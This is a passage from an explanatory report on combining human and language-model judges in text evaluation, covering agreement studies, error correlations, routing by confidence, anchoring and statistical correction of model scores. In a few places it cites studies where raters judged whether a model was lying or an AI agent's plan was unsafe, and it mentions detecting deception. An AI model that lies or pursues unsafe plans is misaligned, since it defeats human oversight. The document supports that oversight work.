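The other study, *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), had crowd workers and LLMs check short promotional sentences about hotels against their source, the hotels' descriptions, and mark unsupported passages. Two people checked each sentence. The researchers measured overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 if two annotators mark exactly the same text and 0 if their marks never overlap. The table ignores differences in the type of error.

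| Length of hotel description | Two groups of people | GPT-4o with each group | Gemma 3 with each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.34 | 0.19 and 0.26 | 0.16 and 0.16 |
| Shorter | 0.28 | 0.27 and 0.29 | 0.20 and 0.23 |

On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with people's about as much as people's marks overlapped with each other. Schmidtová and colleagues write that no LLM reached the human level of agreement, but that is true only for the longer descriptions.

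The human marks are also a poor standard. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, one of which was the false statement that a Dubai hotel's rooms overlooked the Hudson River. In-house experts reviewed 60 of the errors the workers had marked and found that 32 were not errors. This was a bigger problem with long descriptions, perhaps because workers who couldn't quickly find a fact assumed it wasn't there.

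GPT-4o marked far too much as wrong and often gave nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very little but was usually right. Asking the models to be more lenient and showing them an example of a correct sentence made them mark more errors. Some of the difficulty comes from the type of text. A phrase like "a local gem" has no direct support in a hotel description, but the researchers didn't count it as an error because readers expect some enthusiasm in advertising.

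### Whole books

Searching a source is hardest when the source is a book. *FABLES* (2024) examines whether summaries of whole books are faithful, and judging this requires going back to the book.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska et al., 2024) introduced NoCha, a test of how well models check claims against a novel. People who knew recent novels well wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them, each with one true and one false claim about the same event. The model receives the whole book and judges one claim at a time. For example, one true claim on the NoCha website is that a character, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a key opens.

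A model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so a model that calls every claim true scores zero. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that judges 80% of single claims correctly would get about 64% of pairs right if its mistakes were independent.

The models that Karpinska and colleagues tested did much better when a single sentence in the book was enough to answer the question than when they had to combine information from the whole story. They also did worse on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds. Even when a model gave the right answer, its explanation was often wrong, which matters if a person will be reviewing the explanations instead of rereading the book.

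How the claims are written also affects how hard they are to verify. *CLIPPER* (2025), which presents a method for generating such claims automatically, describes NoCha's human-written claims as much harder to verify than its own. NoCha's books are up to 336,000 tokens long.

Models have improved quickly. By August 2025, according to *PRELUDE* (2025), LLMs had "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha. PRELUDE's own test also requires understanding whole books, but it remained difficult for LLMs, even with books from the same period or earlier. One difference is that NoCha's claims summarise parts of the story and often share content with the book, which may make the relevant passages easier to find.

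## When two judges together are better than the better one

People and models often make different mistakes, which is a reason to use both. But adding a second judge can make a score less accurate. Whether it helps depends on how accurate each judge is, how similar their mistakes are, and whether the judges are too strict or too generous.

### Averaging two scores

Suppose a model and a person both score summaries for consistency, and neither is too strict or too generous on average. Let s₁ be the spread (standard deviation) of the better judge's errors, s₂ the spread of the other judge's errors, and r the correlation between the two. If the better judge's score gets a weight of w and the other score gets 1 − w, the variance of the error in the weighted average is

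V = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂

The weight that makes V as small as possible is

w = (s₂² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

This weight is below 1 only if r is less than s₁/s₂. Otherwise, no average with positive weights beats the better judge. The formula comes from economic forecasting, where Bates and Granger proposed it in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022). *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) derives the condition for a gain in the same way, by requiring the best weight to lie between 0 and 1.

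Suppose the model's errors have a spread of 0.6 points and the person's have a spread of 0.9, so s₁/s₂ is 0.67. The table shows the spread of the errors after averaging the two judges' scores.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Plain average | Best weight on the model | Average with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
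| 0.7 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.60 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a plain average has a slightly larger error than the model alone (0.61 against 0.60), while the best weights reduce the error to 0.56. With a correlation of 0.7, the person's score doesn't help at all.

The weights don't have to be exact, so a researcher needs little more than a rough estimate of how much better one judge is. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, any weight on the model between 0.53 and 1 gives a smaller error than using the model alone. Counting the model's score twice and the person's once gives an error of 0.57.

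If the judges are about equally good, a plain average is the safest choice. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) notes that equal weights are often hard to beat in practice, a finding forecasters call the "forecast combination puzzle". Weights estimated from a small sample can easily be wrong.

Averaging works less well for yes/no labels. If a person labels a summary "consistent" and a model labels it "inconsistent", averaging gives a tie. To break it, a researcher needs to know which judge is more reliable or more confident.

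### When the judges are biased

The formula assumes that neither judge is biased. If the better judge is off by b₁ points on average and the other by b₂, their weighted average is off by wb₁ + (1 − w)b₂. The mean squared error is the square of this bias plus V.

Suppose both judges in the example are half a point too strict. Averaging leaves this bias unchanged, so the typical (root-mean-square) error falls only from 0.78 for the model alone to 0.75 for the average with the weights from the table. If instead the model is half a point too strict and the person half a point too generous, the biases cancel in a plain average, and the error falls to 0.61.

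The same problem affects larger groups. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which combining models wasn't enough to remove their bias, but pairing two models with opposite biases improved the results.

Cancelling a bias doesn't make a judge better at finding errors, though. On SummEval, averaging GPT-4o's overly strict consistency scores with Mistral 7B's almost constant 5s would bring many scores closer to the experts', but Mistral would hardly help to find faulty summaries. If a model is always too strict by the same amount, it is simpler to measure that amount on some labelled texts and correct for it.

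### Dividing the criteria between judges

A researcher could give each criterion to whichever judge is better at it instead of averaging their scores. Suppose the person's errors have a spread of 0.6 on coherence and 0.9 on consistency, while the model's have a spread of 0.9 on coherence and 0.6 on consistency. The errors again have a correlation of 0.3. Scoring one criterion for 1,000 texts costs $500 with people and $4 with the model, which is close to what Kasner and colleagues paid to have errors marked.

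| Who scores what | Error on coherence | Error on consistency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person scores both | 0.60 | 0.90 | $1,000 |
| Model scores both | 0.90 | 0.60 | $8 |
| Person scores coherence, model scores consistency | 0.60 | 0.60 | $504 |
| Both score coherence, model alone scores consistency | 0.56 | 0.60 | $508 |
| Both score both | 0.56 | 0.56 | $1,008 |

Dividing the criteria costs half as much as having both judges score everything, and the scores are nearly as good. Since the model costs so little, it makes sense to have it score coherence too. Having the person score consistency is harder to justify, because it costs another $500 and reduces the error only from 0.60 to 0.56.

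It might be better to spend the $500 on a second person to judge coherence. If two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their scores reduces the error to 0.48. If the correlation is 0.7, the error is 0.55, about the same as from combining one person's score with the model's.

All this assumes that each judge is much better at one criterion. In InteractEval, the human and LLM checklists differed by at most about 0.04 in correlation, so dividing the criteria between them would gain very little. The combined checklist's results and the published z-values, again assuming 160 summaries, imply an average correlation over the four criteria of about 0.62 for both the human and the LLM checklists. Using the better checklist for each criterion would raise the average to about 0.64, while the combined checklists reached 0.71.

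Even the gain from 0.62 to 0.64 may not be real, because it comes from picking the winners after seeing the results. If the differences were due to chance, the gain would disappear on new summaries. The combined checklists merged questions rather than scores, so they don't directly test averaging. But when judges are about equally good, the averaging formula also favours combining them over choosing one.

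### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

The formula depends on how strongly people's errors correlate with models' errors. There seems to be no good estimate of this correlation for coherence or consistency in summaries, but there is evidence from other tasks.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that people and models tend to have trouble with the same texts. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and applied one yes/no label per study, such as whether a text was about taxes. The three researchers labelled all the texts themselves, without discussing them, and 13 LLMs labelled the same texts using the same instructions.

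In the seven studies where people agreed most, two models gave different labels about 7.5% of the time when the three people agreed and 25% of the time when they didn't. The other seven studies had similar results (8.5% and 24%). In the first seven studies, the models' labels also matched one person's 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other and 66% of the time when they disagreed.

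With yes/no labels, if two people disagree, the third person's label is always the majority label. So the 66% means that when people disagreed about a text, the models' labels matched the majority's about two thirds of the time.

This seems to contradict Cong and colleagues' finding that the summaries people found hard to judge were almost unrelated to the ones models found hard. But residual hardness is affected by how judges use a five-point scale, and yes/no labels leave less room for such differences. Nakamura and colleagues also gave people and models the same detailed instructions. Their result is probably the better guide to which texts are ambiguous, although it comes from a different task.

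Neither study measures whether people and models make the same errors, and difficult texts alone don't create much correlation. Suppose a fifth of texts are difficult, and a person and a model each misjudge 35% of those and 10% of the rest. If nothing else connects their errors, they will both misjudge the same 3.25% of texts, compared with 2.25% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is only 0.08.

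Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar among nine models. The models decided whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, a task much like checking consistency. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people chose. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among texts of similar difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.06. Most of the correlation therefore came from something other than this kind of difficulty, such as the models' shared tendency to see too many contradictions.

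People may not share such habits, so their errors could correlate less with a model's errors than another model's do. This was the case in two studies that used images. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to spot synthetic images presented as legal evidence. Correctness on the same images correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models.

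Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and several image-recognition programs identify objects in distorted photographs. They estimated how strongly two judges' confidence in each possible answer was correlated, after allowing for which answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs.

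They then found that a person and a program together were more accurate than either two people or two programs only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. Like the rule that r must be below s₁/s₂, their condition compares a correlation with a ratio of the two judges' performance. A program could improve the result even if it was somewhat less accurate than the person, because a second person would have made more of the same mistakes as the first.

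Confidence ratings also helped the researchers combine conflicting answers. With the most distorted photographs, the combination was 64% accurate using only the judges' answers, and 75% accurate when the researchers also used both judges' confidence and allowed for each judge's typical mistakes.

There is less evidence from text. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 2,100 written medical cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems made more accurate diagnoses than either did alone, because the two made systematically different errors. Diagnosing a patient differs from checking a summary, but both require drawing conclusions from a text.

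If these results carry over to summaries, 0.3 or 0.4 is a reasonable first guess for the correlation between the two judges' errors. A researcher should still measure it on texts with reliable labels, because when a label is wrong, both judges appear to make the same error even if both are right. In the example with spreads of 0.6 and 0.9, if the judges' errors are independent but the labels have their own errors with a spread of 0.5, the judges' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.31.

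### More models or more people

Adding more models is cheap, but they repeat many of each other's mistakes. Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

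The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate on the main dataset, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. On two other datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points worse than the best model. A panel can still protect against choosing a bad judge, because a researcher might not have known in advance which model would be best. Qwen3-32B did best on the main dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

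Stronger models aren't necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Using a different kind of automatic judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cheaper judges called decision models made many of the same errors as LLMs.

A study of song lyrics also suggests that models resemble each other. Liyanarachchi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment*, had three people and three older models rate the emotions in 652 lyric segments. In ratings of how positive or negative the emotion was, the correlation reached 0.69 between two of the models but was only 0.29 between one person and GPT-4.

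These correlations are between ratings, not between errors, and two perfect judges would give identical ratings without making any mistakes. The figures are also for particular pairs, and two of the people's ratings of emotional intensity had a correlation of 0.68. The study is therefore weaker evidence of shared mistakes than Kohli's.

It also matters how many people a model is compared with. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had 468 crowd workers rate 900 chatbot responses, with about five ratings per response, on qualities such as whether the chatbot asked clarifying questions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.58 between the model o3 and the average human score, but only 0.32 between a single worker and the average of the others.

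On this task, o3 predicted the group's judgment better than a typical crowd worker did, but that doesn't make it better than the group. In the consistency example, the spread of errors was 0.9 for one person and 0.6 for the model. If different people's errors also have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five people reduces the spread to 0.60, the same as the model's. Combining those five people with the model reduces it to 0.51, compared with 0.56 for one person and the model.

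It also matters who the human judges are. Nakamura and colleagues also hired 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three researchers less than the LLMs did. Five trained raters could therefore be better than a model even if one crowd worker judging the same summaries is not.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured how well 32 models could predict the split in people's opinions on tasks like the one Kohli used. If 60% of people think one sentence supports another, a perfect panel would split the same way. On three datasets, the 32 models were as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most about four people.

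Li and colleagues also show that this number depends on what the panel is for, since a panel can make many different mistakes and still be wrong on average. When they measured how varied the models' errors were, instead of how accurate their combined prediction was, the same panels were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people.

### When people see the model's answer

The formulas assume that someone collects the two scores separately and combines them by a fixed rule. In most experiments on combining people and AI, people instead saw the AI's answer first and then made the final decision, and the results were often disappointing.

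*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
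| Same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but using whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, would have worked even better. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identifying fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with AI help, but the AI alone was 73% accurate. With the same setup and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help.

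Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. If so, a person who is good at judging coherence could benefit from seeing a model's score, while a careless fact-checker might overrule a model that was right, which in the formula means giving too much weight to the worse judge.

The experiments covered many tasks, from classifying images to writing, and used AI systems that are now several years old. Only three tested dividing up the work, by assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but far too uncertain to show a real benefit.

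People may also have done badly because they had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went along. When the AI explained its answers but people got no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people got both such explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (+0.30), although this estimate was also compatible with no benefit. None of the studies directly compared people who received feedback with people who didn't, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

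## Ways to combine human and model judgements in an evaluation

A researcher who uses both people and models has to decide which texts each judges and whether either sees the other's verdict. A model can draft an evaluation for a person to revise, or look up evidence and leave the decision to a person. It can judge the texts where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. It can also score every text while people score a sample, and the researcher then uses the human scores to correct the model's average.

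### The model drafts and a person revises

*Collaborative Evaluation* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presented an early example, CoEval, and applied it to 200 each of five-sentence stories, answers written for five-year-olds and responses to everyday requests. ChatGPT first listed possible criteria, and people approved, revised or deleted them and added others. For the answers written for children, people deleted a criterion about using pictures, because the answers were text only, and added factual accuracy and coherence, which ChatGPT had left out. ChatGPT then scored every text on every criterion, giving reasons and quotations, and five people per task corrected the results.

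People who corrected a draft by ChatGPT took four to five minutes per text, while people who worked without ChatGPT took eight to ten. Those who had drafts changed about 20% of ChatGPT's scores and agreed with each other more than those who didn't (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, compared with 0.64).

The better agreement could be a warning sign of anchoring, which is people's tendency to shift their judgement towards a number or answer they have already seen. Suppose two raters working alone would give Summary A, which gets the closure length wrong, a 2 and a 4 for consistency. If both see a draft score of 5 and move halfway towards it, they give 3.5 and 4.5. Their disagreement has halved, but their average has risen from 3 to 4, further from the right answer.

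Li and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's drafts had not significantly influenced the people correcting them, but some of their results suggest otherwise. In 93 cases, the draft conflicted with the majority of people who worked without one. Those correcting the drafts changed the result to match that majority in only about 29 of these cases. Some of the other drafts may have been reasonable, since the people who worked without drafts often disagreed with each other.

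*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem more clearly. Raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from the model Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. The table shows how often the majority of three raters was right. The figures in the second row are calculated from the other two rows and Sonnet's own accuracy of 65.3%.

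| Questions | Raters alone | Raters shown three answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. The number of questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 127 to about 71 out of every 1,000. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the change.

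Showing raters alternative answers didn't solve the problem. On two of the question sets, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another of the three on the screen was right, raters who picked an answer chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to it. Perhaps they found the wrong answer persuasive for the same reasons Sonnet favoured it.

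The obvious remedy is to show people the model's judgement only after they have recorded their own. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used this order for *WhoSaidIt*, a dataset of short sentences from the language-learning company Duolingo, labelled for what they reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. Relabelling a whole collection of about 195,000 texts would have cost too much, so the researchers mostly chose sentences where a model disagreed with the existing label. An annotator labelled each sentence again before anyone considered the model's answer. A senior expert then reviewed some of the remaining disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

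Gao and colleagues didn't measure whether this reduced anchoring. GPT-4o had also helped develop the labelling guidelines, so it could still influence the annotators indirectly. But the procedure preserves an independent human judgement, which a researcher can compare with the model's.

It also loses most of the time that CoEval saved, because the person has to do the whole task. A reasonable compromise is to let a model draft the criteria, which people have time to discuss, but not the scores. The researcher can then save time by asking for a second look only where the person's and the model's scores differ.

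### The model keeps the texts it is confident about

In routing by text, a model judges the cases where its confidence is above a threshold, and people judge the rest. The threshold is hard to set because models tend to be overconfident. A model whose stated confidence is 90% may agree with people much less than 90% of the time.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. The researcher picks a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human raters, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. People then label a few hundred cases. The researcher starts with the cases in which the model is most confident and gradually lowers the threshold. At each step, the researcher counts how often the model disagrees with people and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. The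 researcher stops before this limit exceeds the 10% disagreement that the target allows.

For example, suppose 200 labelled cases are above a threshold and the model disagrees with people on 12 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 6% and its upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate of 8% would still be below the target, but the upper limit would be about 11%, so the threshold would be too low.

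To get better confidence estimates, Jung and colleagues showed the model examples of individual people's choices and had it judge as each of them might. If the simulated judgements disagreed, they treated the model's confidence as low. They also saved money by starting with a cheap model and passing uncertain cases to more expensive ones.

One test used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement. The researchers repeated it 1,000 times with different random samples.

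| Rule | Pairs the models judged | Repetitions that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4's confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Observed disagreement below 10% (GPT-4) | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Upper limit below 10% (three models) | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show that the upper limit made the target much more reliable, and the models still judged almost as many pairs as without it.

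The guarantee covers only agreement with people. If people often miss factual errors, a model can meet the target by missing the same ones. The guarantee also requires the new texts to resemble the labelled ones, although the method still worked when Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from different chatbots.

Jung and colleagues left the remaining cases unjudged. Giving them to people makes sense, but people also disagree more on these cases. In a test with chatbot answers, an average of 82% of raters sided with the majority on the cases the models skipped, compared with 90% on the cases the models judged, so one person's opinion may not be enough.

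Routing texts to people improves accuracy only if they judge those texts better than the model does. The gain is the share of texts sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those texts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, measured this gain in *Human-AI Complementarity*. A model and crowd workers used web searches to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. The model checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those checks that reached the same verdict.

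The model was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of crowd workers 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Having people judge these sentences, 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. The researchers picked one of the best thresholds after seeing the results, which makes the gain look slightly larger, but a range of other thresholds also helped.

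Later attempts on a wider range of tasks did worse. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and crowd workers on questions about long texts, science, facts and deception. Routing questions between them raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added at most that many percentage points.

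In Shi and colleagues' study, people and models were about equally accurate, and routing each item perfectly to either people or Sonnet would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But the 260 combinations of methods and data they tried were on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two judges alone, even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

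The main problem is that models can be confident when they are wrong. Sonnet reported more confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Most of these tasks differ from judging summaries, so routing could work better for summaries. To find out, a researcher can have people judge a sample of the texts the model judged with low confidence and a sample of those it judged with high confidence. The first sample shows whether people are better than the model on the texts they would receive, and the second shows how many errors would go uncaught.

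### The model finds evidence and a person decides

Jain and colleagues also tested whether their model could help people check the 280 difficult sentences. For each sentence, the model could show its search results, quotations from the sources, and its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Different groups of crowd workers saw different combinations of these, and a "debate" group saw two opposing arguments.

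The table compares people who had help with people who had none. It separates the sentences the model judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly, including for people who couldn't see the model's verdict.

| What people saw | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0% and 61.5%) |
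| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy overall. The full explanation with a verdict helped most when the model was right, but people over-relied on it and, when the model was wrong, made mistakes they would have avoided alone. The model was often wrong on these sentences, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

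Jain and colleagues then combined routing with this kind of help by showing people quotations for the low-confidence sentences. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing without help and 87.7% for the model alone.

Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice, because the researchers had collected the unaided judgements earlier and people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, individual crowd workers without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. In that later round, quotations no longer helped the workers, and seeing the model's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Routing with unaided judgements reached 90.3%.

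For summaries, a model could do this by placing each claim beside the most relevant passage in the article, without indicating whether the two match. For Summary A, the checker would see "It will be shut for seven weeks" next to "stay shut for eleven weeks". Krishna and colleagues similarly highlighted passages for annotators, but this didn't make the annotators more accurate, perhaps because they already made few mistakes.

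Some errors have no matching passage in the source. If a summary adds that a bridge opened in 1932, the model can only show the closest passage it finds, and the checker has to decide whether to search the rest of the article. A checker who trusts the model's search too much could also reject a true claim because the model missed the supporting passage.

A model can also help by dividing a task into smaller questions, but these may not address the original task. Xu and colleagues tried this with questions that were difficult for GPT-5-mini. It helped with questions about long stories, though they tested at most 30, but it didn't help at all to detect deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model could produce questions about the advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

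### Correcting the model's average

Often a researcher only wants to know how good a system's texts are on average, not which ones are bad. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the difficulty. A few human labels give an imprecise average, while many model scores give a precise but biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

corrected average = average model score on all texts + average of (human score − model score) on the labelled texts

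Suppose a model gives 10,000 texts an average score of 3.4. People score 200 of these texts, chosen at random, and their scores average 0.3 higher than the model's on the same texts. The corrected average is 3.7.

The precision of this estimate depends on how much the human-minus-model difference varies from text to text. It doesn't matter if the model is always 0.3 points too strict, because the correction removes that bias. Suppose both human and model scores have a spread of 1.0, and the differences have a spread of 0.6. The human average alone has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 1.0/√200, which is 0.071. The standard error of the corrected average is

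√(1.0²/10,000 + 0.6²/200) = 0.044

To get the same precision without the model, people would have to label about 526 texts (1/0.0436²).

If the differences between human and model scores had a spread above 1.0, the correction would make the estimate less precise than the 200 human scores alone. When human and model scores have the same spread, this happens if their correlation is below about 0.5. The table shows how many human scores would be needed without the correction to match the precision of the 200 with it.

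| Correlation between human and model scores | Spread of the differences | Simple correction | Correction with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 909 | 970 |
| 0.82 | 0.60 | 526 | 586 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 323 | 385 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 196 | 265 |
| 0.40 | 1.10 | 164 | 237 |

The last column uses a variant that gives the model's scores less weight when they are less informative. In principle, this can't do worse than ignoring the model, but the researcher has to estimate the weight from the labelled texts, and the estimate may be poor when there are few labels.

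Shen and colleagues found similar correlations on SummEval, where GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 on coherence and 0.56 on consistency. If the two sets of scores had the same spread, the simple correction would make the coherence estimate worse and the consistency estimate slightly better. A researcher therefore has to check the spread of the differences between human and model scores separately for each criterion.

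Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, in theory, no such correction can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They found even smaller savings in practice. The table suggests why it is hard to do better. With the best weight and an unlimited number of model scores, the share of labels saved is the square of the correlation, so saving half requires a correlation of 0.71.

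### What the human labels have to be

The correction treats the human scores as the truth. This is reasonable for coherence if the raters resemble the intended readers, but it can give badly wrong results for consistency.

Suppose 20% of 10,000 summaries contain a factual error and a model flags 19%. Crowd workers check a random sample but miss half of the faulty summaries, so they flag 10%. Using their labels to correct the model's figure moves the estimate from 19% to about 10%, further from the true rate. Adding more model scores would make this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20%.

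Labels for consistency should therefore come from adjudication. Two people and the model independently check each summary in the sample. Someone who doesn't know which checker flagged what then compares every flagged passage with the article. This removes false alarms and keeps errors that only one checker noticed. It can't recover errors that all three missed, but there should be fewer of those.

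The sample also has to represent all the summaries. Gao and colleagues looked for disagreements, which is a good way to find wrong labels, but an error rate calculated from those cases alone would be far too high.

### Choosing which texts people label

A model's scores can also help a researcher pick a better sample of texts for humans to score. If a random sample happens to contain too many of the texts that the model scored highly, the human average will probably be too high as well. To avoid this, the researcher can sort the texts into ten groups by model score and sample the same share of each group. The estimate is then the average of the human scores, with each group weighted by its size.

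Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared this with other methods in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used datasets in which people had labelled every item, revealed a quarter of the labels to each method, and measured how far its estimate was from the true average. Three datasets recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred. A fourth recorded whether cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems, which is close to checking consistency.

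The table shows the mean squared error relative to sampling from ten groups, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Preferences | Evidence for answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1.07 to 1.62 | About 1.5 to 3 for most systems |
| Equal share of each of ten groups | 1 | 1 |
| Equal share plus the best possible linear correction | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| More labels where the scores suggest human labels will vary | 0.93 to 1.04 | 0.51 to 1.72 |

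The correction added little because the sample already had the right mix of high and low model scores. Sampling by score is also safer. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores so that they contained no information, the results were about as good as with a simple random sample.

The last row of the table shows how giving some groups more labels than others can help or hurt an estimate. For one system, all the human labels in the five lowest groups were the same, so it made sense to label fewer of those answers. For another, the automatic scores in the top group were close to 1, but the evidence supported only 77% of those answers. The method still cut the number of labels in this group from 25 to 5, and the estimate became much worse because the scores were too high.

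Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, also recommends collecting more human ratings where a model predicts them poorly, and explains how to calculate the number needed. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that relying on the model's own confidence to find these cases is risky. Labels from a similar earlier evaluation would be a better guide.

A pilot, a small first round of labelling, can provide this information, but using it to decide how many more labels each group gets creates another problem. If the pilot labels in one group happen to be very similar, that group gets few additional labels, and the unrepresentative pilot labels count heavily in its average. When Liu and colleagues chose the number of labels this way and averaged all of them, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

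More accurate averages also don't always lead to better rankings. Using the scores to decide how many labels each group got improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% when every group got an equal share. Researchers who want to choose between systems should test how well the method makes that choice.

### A plan for 1,000 summaries

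Suppose the Harwick newspaper has 1,000 summaries of its articles, all from one system. It wants their average scores for coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance, and a list of those with factual errors.

The first step is to decide what each judge should do. Readers and the model score each summary's coherence and fluency from 1 to 5 without seeing the article. For consistency, they decide whether the summary contains any claim that the article doesn't support. For relevance, they list the article's key facts and calculate the percentage that the summary includes. The model judges all 1,000 summaries, with a separate request for each criterion, and nobody else sees the results yet.

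The newspaper then runs a pilot with 100 summaries chosen at random. Three people score coherence and fluency. To compare a person with the model fairly, the newspaper measures how far each one's scores are from the average of the other two people's. Two editors list key facts, and the newspaper compares one editor's list and the model's list with the other editor's. Two checkers look for factual errors, and a third person adjudicates. The checkers and the model also receive a mix of sound summaries and 50 in which someone has deliberately changed a fact.

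These are invented results for the pilot:

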